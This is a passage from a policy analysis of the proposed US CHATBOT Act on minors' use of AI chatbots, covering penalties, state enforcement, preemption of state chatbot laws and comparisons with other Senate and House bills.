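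The bill as introduced gives the FTC only its usual jurisdiction, which excludes most nonprofits. A charity that ran a chatbot for teenagers would be a covered entity, and a state attorney general could sue it, but the FTC probably couldn't.

### Counting violations

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The FTC set that amount in January 2025 and normally raises it with inflation every January. It seems to have stayed the same in 2026, as did the penalties in the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026), but it could well be higher by the time the CHATBOT Act took effect.

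If a company opens accounts for 2,000 users it knows are teens, contacts none of their parents, and leaves the accounts open for 30 days, the maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day of a single company-wide failure | 30 | $1.6 million |
| Each account | 2,000 | $106 million |
| Each missing notice and each missing consent | 4,000 | $212 million |
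| Each account on each day | 60,000 | $3.2 billion |

The introduced text doesn't settle which is right. The FTC Act counts each day of a "continuing failure" to comply with a rule as a separate violation, but failing to get consent may not be a continuing failure. Section 4 requires consent before the teen creates an account, so the company arguably breaks the rule once, on the day the account opens. Daily counting fits the protective settings better, because the company has to keep them in place for as long as the account exists.

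Actual penalties are usually far below the theoretical maximum. A court must consider the company's culpability, record and ability to pay, and the effect on its business, but most companies settle before a court does so. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million, then a record under COPPA, over its game *Fortnite*. At that year's maximum penalty per violation, about 5,900 violations would have been enough to reach that sum, and *Fortnite* had hundreds of millions of players. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million in a case about children's voice recordings on its Alexa assistant, which is more like a chatbot than *Fortnite* is.

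CCIA wants Congress to give companies a chance to fix a violation before anyone can sue, and to make the FTC prove that a consumer suffered actual harm. Requiring proof of harm would severely weaken the consent rule. If a company lets a 15-year-old open an account without asking her parents and she uses it for chemistry homework, it has broken section 4, but the FTC would struggle to show that she was harmed. A chance to fix violations is more defensible for technical mistakes, such as a confusing explanation of a setting. If it applied to every violation, a company could ignore the consent rule until the FTC noticed.

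### What state attorneys general could do

A state attorney general could ask a federal court to order a company to stop violating the act, or to pay residents damages or restitution. The introduced text doesn't mention civil penalties in these state suits, so a state might recover little for a family that had paid nothing for the account.

To enforce the bill, a state attorney general must have reason to believe that a company is violating section 3 or 4, which contain the family account and consent rules. States might also be able to enforce the parental controls in section 5 indirectly, because sections 3 and 4 require a family account "that meets the requirements described in section 5". For example, a state could argue that a company whose accounts lack a working time limit has violated section 3. Only the FTC could enforce the ban on targeted advertising in section 6 and the limits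 on using age data in section 7.

It is unclear whether states could enforce the duties on suicide and obscene material that the committee added. If the committee put them in a new section and didn't add that section to the list on which states can sue, only the FTC could enforce them. The sponsors' accounts of the committee text don't cover its enforcement provisions. CCIA complained about state enforcement two days before the markup, which suggests that the revised draft still allowed it in some form.

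Before suing, the state must send the FTC a copy of its complaint, unless that isn't feasible. The FTC can then join the case and appeal. If the FTC has already sued a company, no state may sue it under the bill "for that violation" until the FTC's case ends. A state that sued first can continue its case.

The quoted words do not make clear exactly which state suits are barred. If the FTC sued over teens' accounts, Ohio could presumably still sue the same company over its family accounts for younger children. It is less clear whether Ohio could sue over teens' accounts that the company opened after the FTC filed its complaint. The bar covers only suits under the bill, so Ohio could sue under its own consumer protection law at any time.

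States already use such laws against chatbot companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The bill would give states a more specific rule to enforce, and it is easier to prove that a company never asked for a parent's consent than to prove that its product was unfair.

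CCIA wants the FTC to have exclusive authority so that companies don't face different interpretations in different states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which shares most of CCIA's concerns, accepts enforcement by both the FTC and state attorneys general. The Chamber's position is more convincing because the FTC polices most of the economy and can bring only a few such cases a year, and the introduced text already lets it intervene if a state interprets the law oddly.

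### Can families still sue?

Section 8 doesn't give parents or teens a right to sue, and since 2001 the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to infer such a right when Congress didn't write one. The committee probably didn't add one. At the same markup, it removed the private right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The Chamber argues that private lawsuits produce inconsistent outcomes and divert money from compliance.

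Lawsuits like those brought by families of teenagers who died would probably survive, because they rest on state law about negligence and defective products. Section 9 displaces a state "law, rule, or regulation" only where it conflicts with the bill. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boat safety law did not cover ordinary injury claims. Unlike the CHATBOT Act as introduced, that law also had a clause expressly preserving such claims.

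Even without the clause, a conflict seems unlikely. A company can get the parental consent the bill requires and also design a chatbot that doesn't help a boy plan his suicide, which a jury might require. In 2023 a federal appeals court let children pursue state privacy claims against Google over conduct that would also have violated COPPA, even though COPPA displaces state law in somewhat broader terms than section 9 does.

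The bill could also affect the evidence in these cases. Many states let a plaintiff use the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a family could point to a company's failure to get consent even though it couldn't sue over that alone. A company that had followed the bill would present this as evidence that it had been careful. Jurors usually wouldn't have to accept that, but some might be persuaded. Adding a sentence to the bill to preserve state injury claims would at least prevent arguments about whether the cases can proceed.

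### Which state laws would survive

Under section 9 of the introduced text, the bill preempts, or overrides, a related state law "only to the extent" that the state law conflicts with the bill. Courts generally find a conflict where a company can't obey both laws. They sometimes also find one where the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, which is much easier to allege.

Under Section 9, the bill also does not prohibit a state from enacting a law that provides "greater protection to children". The bill defines a child as someone under 13, so this clause does not cover a state law that gives stronger protection to 15-year-olds. The bill overrides such a law only if the two conflict.

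The gap matters only when a state law conflicts with the bill. Suppose a state caps minors' chatbot sessions at one hour, and a father with a family account sets his daughter's limit at two. If she is 12, the clause protects the state's cap. If she is 15, the company could argue that Congress gave the decision to her father and that the cap obstructs it. The state could answer that section 5 lets parents "limit" a minor's time but doesn't promise that they can extend it, so the company can apply the shorter limit. The state's argument is stronger, but the state shouldn't need to make it. California may face this dispute soon, since the package its governor signed in September includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

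A state law that let 16-year-olds keep their conversations private from their parents would conflict more clearly with the bill. The bill requires a family account to give the parent a full record, so a company that offered one to a 16-year-old's parent couldn't obey both laws, and the federal law would override the state's. If the state extended the same privacy to 12-year-olds, it would argue that it was giving children greater protection, while a parent who wanted the record would argue that it was giving them less. The introduced text doesn't define "greater".

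The committee may have fixed the problem with teens. CCIA wrote that the bills "now expressly establish federal minimum standards" and leave states free to add requirements. The word "now" suggests that the clause had changed since April, but CCIA was describing three bills together and didn't quote the new wording. If the clause still refers only to "children", changing that to "children and teens" would fix the problem.

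### How many states have chatbot laws

Fifteen states together have at least 18 chatbot laws. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 in those states, and California and New York have each enacted at least one more since. Only five states had passed such laws by the end of 2025, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

Other counts are lower because they cover fewer kinds of law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers only laws on companion chatbots, although five of the twelve apply to any bot that simulates human conversation. Three of the laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were in effect when it was written in September. The other nine take effect in 2027.

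### Obeying a state law and the bill together

**California's SB 243** is already in force. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a company that knows a user of its companion chatbot is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, repeat the disclosure every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Under the introduced text of the CHATBOT Act, a parent could set the federal AI label to appear only once a day, but the company could still show California's notice every three hours and so comply with both. California's content rule is stricter than the committee's duty on obscene material, so the two don't conflict.

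SB 243 also lets people sue. Section 8 does not bar private suits under state law, so a company would have a weak argument that these suits conflict with Congress's choice to leave enforcement to public agencies.

**Oregon's SB 1546** takes effect in 2027. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next, as Tobey and colleagues explain. The committee text requires the referral and, in some cases, an alert to a parent. A company can comply with both for most teens. They could conflict if clinicians advised against alerting a parent who had abused the teen, but Oregon's rule is mainly about how the chatbot intervenes, and the committee text may have an exception for such cases.

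From 1 January, New York's October law bars companion chatbots from telling minors that they are real people with emotions, flattering them or encouraging them to keep secrets, according to Levy. The state's attorney general can seek damages, or ask a court to shut down a chatbot or have data destroyed. The CHATBOT Act as introduced doesn't regulate what a chatbot says, so a company can obey New York's rules without breaking any federal one. An order to destroy data might conflict with the Act if it covered conversations that a parent had a federal right to read. A court could avoid that by giving the parent a copy first.

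A few of the other state laws would interact with the bill without conflicting with it. Colorado's law requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. The CHATBOT Act as introduced neither requires nor forbids this, and the FTC could cite a company's estimate that a user in Denver is 14. The federal disclaimer about age checks would therefore spare companies very little in Colorado.

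### One national standard or a federal minimum

CCIA argues that a federal minimum would leave companies with overlapping and possibly inconsistent obligations. It expects every state to claim that its own rules are more protective, which would leave courts, instead of Congress, to define the standard. It also says small businesses and new entrants would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The Chamber likewise wants a single national standard, preferably as part of a general privacy law, because it thinks differing state rules discourage small businesses from adopting technology. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that complicates compliance without protecting children.

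Most bills never become law, so their number overstates the problem. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026, about seven for every law enacted so far.

The laws that do pass also have a lot in common. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compares twelve of them and finds them "more alike than they are different". All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Where the rules differ only in strictness, a company can build one product that meets the strictest. For example, according to Gluck and Fryc, California and Oregon require reminders for minors every three hours, while Georgia and Washington require them every hour, so an hourly reminder would meet the timing rules in all four states.

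State laws that differ in kind are more expensive to comply with. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, whereas most states require only reasonable measures to prevent them. California's September law requires a risk assessment and an independent audit. New York's law prohibits a dozen features, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several are so broad or undefined that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". OpenAI can pay lawyers to work out what each state requires. A company with five employees might decide not to admit minors, or not to operate in New York.

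One argument for letting states go further is that the federal bill covers little. The introduced text's only provision on flattery, romantic role-play or chatbots that claim to be human is a label that a parent can switch off. If that text also set the maximum that states could require, it would override New York's rules on all of these without replacing them. The committee text's duties on suicide and obscene material fill only part of the gap. A federal minimum already guarantees some protection to teens in states without a chatbot law. Making it a maximum as well would not protect those teens any further, and would reduce protection for teens in states with stronger laws.

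States can also revise their laws faster than Congress can. California passed SB 243 in 2025 and added the audit requirement a year later, while Congress hasn't extended COPPA's consent rule to teenagers in the 28 years since it passed the law. Nobody yet knows whether audits or bans on certain features protect minors better, so it would be premature to stop California and New York from trying both.

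Congress could still require the same wording for the AI label and the same accepted methods of parental consent in every state. Few families would lose anything, and small companies would save some legal fees. States could keep their power to regulate how companies design chatbots and what chatbots may say to minors.

However, Section 9 can't protect state laws from other federal legislation. Senate negotiators are drafting a separate AI bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Axios reported that House Democrats have objected to preemption language in the House children's package. If either measure passed without an exception for stricter chatbot laws, states could lose rules that the CHATBOT Act would have left in place.

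## Other bills in Congress and the negotiations with the House

The CHATBOT Act is one of at least five Senate bills on minors and chatbots, and the House has passed its own chatbot rules as part of a larger package. The CHATBOT Act would leave most decisions to parents. The other bills would make more of those decisions by law, and one would bar minors from using companion chatbots even if their parents approved.

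### Five Senate bills

The table uses the text of the CHATBOT Act as introduced. For the Youth AI Privacy Act, it uses the substitute text by Ed Markey, the bill's sponsor. It leaves out the four amendments that the Commerce Committee added in August because their wording isn't public.

| Bill | Chatbots covered | Age rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Services that mainly provide an open-ended chatbot | No required checks; applies to users the company knows are under 18 | Family accounts for children, parental consent for teens | FTC; state attorneys general for some duties | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
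| GUARD Act | Mainly companion chatbots | Companies must verify that every companion user is an adult | No companion chatbots for anyone under 18 | US Attorney General; states can seek court orders | Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0; on the Senate calendar since May |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction | Same as the CHATBOT Act | Limits on memory, advertising and design | FTC and state attorneys general | Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
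| SAFE KIDS Act | General and companion chatbots | Companies must estimate age and treat users as under 18 unless shown to be adults | Risk assessments, safeguards and yearly audits | FTC | Introduced on 23 June; parts are now in the CHATBOT Act |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Educational, companion and health chatbots | Age assurance | Stricter rules for riskier kinds of chatbot | FTC and state attorneys general | Introduced in late July |

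Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties. The Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the bill, eWeek reports. The vote came in the same week that Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but had "questions and concerns" about data privacy and security, according to Roll Call.

The committee had narrowed the bill. As introduced, it would have made everyone who used any chatbot open an account and prove their age. The version the committee reported on 11 May, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), requires this only for an "AI companion". Other chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not claim to be licensed professionals. A search engine that counted as a chatbot would need the notices but not the age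 checks.

That version defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction and does at least one of three things: show persistent affection, engage in exchanges involving the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona that it presents as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. ChatGPT could meet the second condition whenever a lonely user confides in it. Because the definition covers the whole chatbot rather than individual conversations, OpenAI might have to choose between barring minors from ChatGPT and making it respond less warmly when they confide in it.

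Curtis and Schiff introduced the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (SAFE KIDS Act; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 June. Under the bill, independent auditors would test each chatbot every year through controlled accounts, without reading real children's conversations. The chatbot's company would send the results to the FTC and publish a summary.

The audit rules in the U.S. Senate text have a drafting problem. The company must pay for its audit, but the auditor must not have received any compensation from a chatbot company in the previous three years and must certify that it will receive none during the audit. Taken literally, these rules would bar a firm that took a fee for auditing OpenAI in 2027 from auditing any chatbot company again until 2030. Exempting audit fees would fix this.

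The CHAT Act 2.0 sorts chatbots into tiers by their intended purpose. The Office of Senator Jon Husted's *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the strictest rules as limits on memory, risk assessments before release, and professional supervision of therapeutic AI. The bill leaves out customer-service and video game bots, which industry had worried about. Husted's office doesn't explain which tier a general assistant such as ChatGPT belongs in. That is the hardest question for any bill that sorts chatbots by purpose, because the same assistant can act as tutor, friend and therapist in one evening.

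### A 14-year-old with a nightly companion

Suppose Maya is 14 and talks to a companion character called Leo from 10 to 11 every night. The company knows her age, but her parents don't know about Leo.

Under the CHATBOT Act as introduced, the company would have to close Maya's account unless a parent consented. If her mother consented to an ordinary account, the notifications and badges would stop and a time limit would apply. The chatbot, Leo, could still tell Maya every night that it loved her. It could also draw on everything she had told it, because the bill limits memory only in family accounts.

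Maya would lose access to Leo under the GUARD Act, because the company would have to freeze her account 180 days after the bill became law and could reopen it only for a verified adult. Her parents could not authorize an exception, and each violation could cost the company up to $250,000. Maya might then spend more time with friends, start confiding in a general assistant, or find a companion app that does not comply with US law. There is little evidence on which is most likely, although researchers could learn something from Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for users under 18.

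Under the Youth AI Privacy Act, Maya could keep using her chatbot, Leo, and her parents might never find out, but Leo could not base its replies on personal data from earlier nights. The U.S. Senate substitute allows a chatbot to use a minor's personal data to shape its replies only if it collected the data in the current session. A session ends 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever comes first. Maya leaves 23 hours between conversations, so each one starts a new session.

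This rule favors heavier use. If Maya also wrote to Leo before school and in the afternoon, she would never leave a 12-hour gap, and Leo could remember her for three days at a time. A rule that ended each session at a fixed hour would not reward her for writing more often.

The SAFE KIDS Act would let Maya keep Leo but change how the character behaves. The company could not knowingly or recklessly offer her a chatbot whose output was designed to make her rely mainly on it for emotional support or to discourage her from taking breaks. At least every 30 minutes, she would see a notice that Leo is AI. If her parents set up controls, they could block the app after 9 p.m. and see which chatbots she used and for how long, but the bill doesn't require companies to show them transcripts.

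Some of these rules would be hard to apply. The SAFE KIDS Act also restricts role-play that "materially interferes with real-world relationships", and a company can't judge that from Maya's messages alone. If a teenager writes that she skipped a party to talk to Leo, that may be a sign of interference, but she might not have wanted to go anyway.

Of these bills, the CHAT Act 2.0 would restrict romantic interactions most strictly. According to Husted's office, it would bar companion chatbots from romantic or emotionally manipulative interactions with minors. It would also require limits on use and reminders to take a break.

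The bills would differ more if Maya had claimed to be 19 when she signed up. The CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act would protect her only if the company had enough clues to her real age. The GUARD Act would require proof that she was an adult. The SAFE KIDS Act would require the company to estimate her age, but the estimate could wrongly classify her as an adult.

### Where the two Commerce Committee bills clash

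The committee approved the CHATBOT Act and Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act on the same morning, so Congress could pass both. The bills cover very similar design features, including rewards, notifications and messages that the chatbot sends unprompted. Markey's bill also covers typing bubbles and other signals that imitate a person. The CHATBOT Act requires these features to be off by default but lets a parent with a family account turn them on, while Markey's bill bans them for every known minor. A company could comply with both bills by never offering the features, but parents would then have no choice to make about them.

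The CHATBOT Act as introduced bans only targeted advertising, so a girl who asks about running shoes could still see an ad for them. Markey's substitute bans all advertising to known minors. It also bans recommendations materially influenced by a financial deal with the seller, which matters because a chatbot can work a paid recommendation into an ordinary answer. The chatbot could still recommend the shoes if no such deal materially influenced its advice. A company that obeyed both bills would show minors no ads, so the CHATBOT Act's exceptions would have no effect.

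Conversation records would cause a more serious conflict. The CHATBOT Act requires companies to give parents in a family account the full record, along with tools to analyze it. Markey's substitute allows a company to process what a known minor types only to produce replies and to find or address risks of harm, and it defines processing to include organizing and analyzing. A tool that warned Maya's mother about self-harm would be allowed, but one that summarized Maya's history homework probably wouldn't.

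The session rule could also interfere with safety measures. If a company flagged an account because a boy had said he wanted to die, the flag would be personal data from that session, and Markey's substitute would forbid the company from using it to shape replies in later sessions. Read literally, the substitute also prevents the company from using the age on his account to make replies safer, because the company collected his age when he signed up. Under the CHATBOT Act's committee text, by contrast, companies are expected to treat minors differently on suicide and obscene material.

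Judges try to read federal laws so that each has some effect, and they would probably not stop a company from acting on a user's age. It would be better for Congress to settle the matter in the bills, where it could add one sentence exempting safety measures from the session rule and another allowing the records that the CHATBOT Act requires. The committee's four amendments may already do some of this.

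### The 30-day limit on memory

As introduced, Markey's bill would have required the FTC to decide how long a chatbot could use a minor's data. LaCasse reports that Markey agreed to drop that rulemaking, and the substitute set the limits itself. A parent who gave verifiable consent could extend the sessions to a maximum of 30 days, though Casper describes 30 days as the default.

Cruz proposed an amendment to remove the maximum and the default automatic deletion. He accepted that a default period made sense but wanted parents to be able to choose another or opt out. Cruz gave language learning as an example at the markup, according to Liu, and Cantwell replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Markey opposed the amendment and defended the limit as a guardrail against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors".

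LaCasse writes that the amendment passed 15 to 13 along party lines, but Casper writes that the committee kept the cap. The Senate Commerce Committee record supports LaCasse, because it lists "Cruz 1, as modified" among the amendments to the bill. The record doesn't include a tally for the amendment or details of the modification, so Cruz may have accepted a longer cap instead of none. Most likely the 30-day cap is gone and some default remains.

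A Spanish tutor would be worse if it forgot each month which verbs a student gets wrong. But the student could paste in a list of those verbs at the start of a new session, since the rule allows anything she provides during the session. Maya could do the same with a summary of her history with Leo, so the cap would slow a determined teenager more than stop her.

The cap also does little about Markey's concern that extended conversations make safeguards less effective, because Maya could send 500 messages in a single evening without reaching any limit in his substitute. The CHATBOT Act's memory control would deal with this better, because a parent can set it as a number of inputs. The cap is better suited to Markey's other concern, a child's growing attachment to a chatbot that retains information about her.

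Letting parents remove the cap is reasonable for tutoring chatbots but harder to defend for companion chatbots. Congress could keep a cap that parents can't remove for companion chatbots and let parents decide whether to keep it for others, although it would again have to define a companion chatbot.

Markey still supported the bill after losing the vote. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) calls the result "a huge step forward". EPIC also still supports the bill, though it regrets that the committee weakened parts of it. SAN's *The privacy paradox* describes civil rights groups as divided. Liu reports that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partners objected that the committee's bills set no enforceable federal rules on AI transparency, discrimination or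 personal data for people of all ages.

### What the House passed

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), on Monday, 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) appeared that evening. Liu's August article wrongly implies that the bill passed in July. Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) gives the vote as 267 to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, so the bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

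Most of the package concerns social media, pornography, video games and data privacy. Its chatbot rules are in Title IV, the SAFE BOTs Act. In the text that went to the floor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), a minor is anyone under 17, and a company that provides a chatbot to minors must:

- disclose that the chatbot is AI at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks;
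- give details of a crisis hotline when the minor brings up suicide;
- have reasonable policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use;
- have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

The chatbot may not claim to be a licensed professional. Title IV doesn't require parental consent, parental controls or limits on memory.

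Maya would barely notice these rules. She would see one notice when she first used Leo and another if she asked whether Leo was AI. She talks to Leo for an hour a night, so she would never reach the three-hour reminder. A separate part of the package would raise COPPA's age limit for a child from under 13 to under 14, but Maya is just over the new limit.

The House text is broader than the CHATBOT Act in one respect, because it covers a user if the company knows "or should have known" that the user is a minor. Critics say the CHATBOT Act uses the same standard. A mistake would matter much less under the House rules, since an adult mistaken for a teenager would get some unnecessary notices but would keep the account.

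The House package would also produce more informative research. It orders a four-year study by the National Institutes of Health, which would follow minors over time to assess chatbots' effects on loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The main study in the CHATBOT Act as introduced must report within a year.

Title IV overrides a state rule only where the two conflict, and it lets states give "greater protection to minors". This wording is clearer than the CHATBOT Act's introduced text, which mentions only children, but it still leaves out 17-year-olds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports that negotiators had revised the package shortly before the vote to meet Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws.

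### Why senators call the package toothless

The senators' complaint is mainly about social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable measures against specified harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation, a legal obligation called a duty of care. The House version omits this duty. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identifies this as the main difference between the chambers.

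Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate bill, said at the August markup that the Senate would not accept the House version, which she called "toothless" and "a pale imitation", Casper reports. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* attributes "toothless" to several senators. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and her cosponsor, had called the revised House text "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Their bill has 75 cosponsors, so they have little reason to give way before a Senate vote.

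"Toothless" also describes most of Title IV. A company could comply by adding a few notices and policies, and a companion app could keep the features that bring lonely teenagers back every night. But the House rules would not cut any teenager off from chatbots, and they would carry less legal risk than a consent rule. House members could fairly present them as a minimum that states may exceed.

### Where the talks stand

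Cruz's planned talks with the House had produced no public agreement by early December 2026, and the bills expire on 3 January 2027. The GUARD Act had no date for a floor vote when PYMNTS (2026) covered it in May, and there has been no sign of one since.

To combine the bills without starting over, the Senate could take up H.R. 7757, replace the text with Senate bills, including the CHATBOT Act, and send it back to the House. The House could then accept the new text, amend it or ask for a conference, in which members of both chambers work out a compromise. Either chamber could still block the whole package over the duty of care, even if nobody objected to the chatbot provisions.

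The easiest compromise on chatbots would keep the AI labels, crisis referrals and room for stronger state laws that both sides already support. Parental consent would be harder to agree on, because nothing in the House's chatbot title resembles it. The chambers would also have to decide whether to protect users up to 17 or up to 18. The House exempts services whose chat function is incidental to their main purpose, while the Senate committee may have removed a similar limit from the CHATBOT Act.

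Nothing published links the CHATBOT Act to the broader Senate bill that would override state AI laws. Negotiators would have a reason to combine them, since protections for children could win over members who dislike overriding state laws. Supporters of the CHATBOT Act would then need to make sure that the combined bill kept the Act's clause preserving stronger state laws and that nothing else in the bill canceled that clause.
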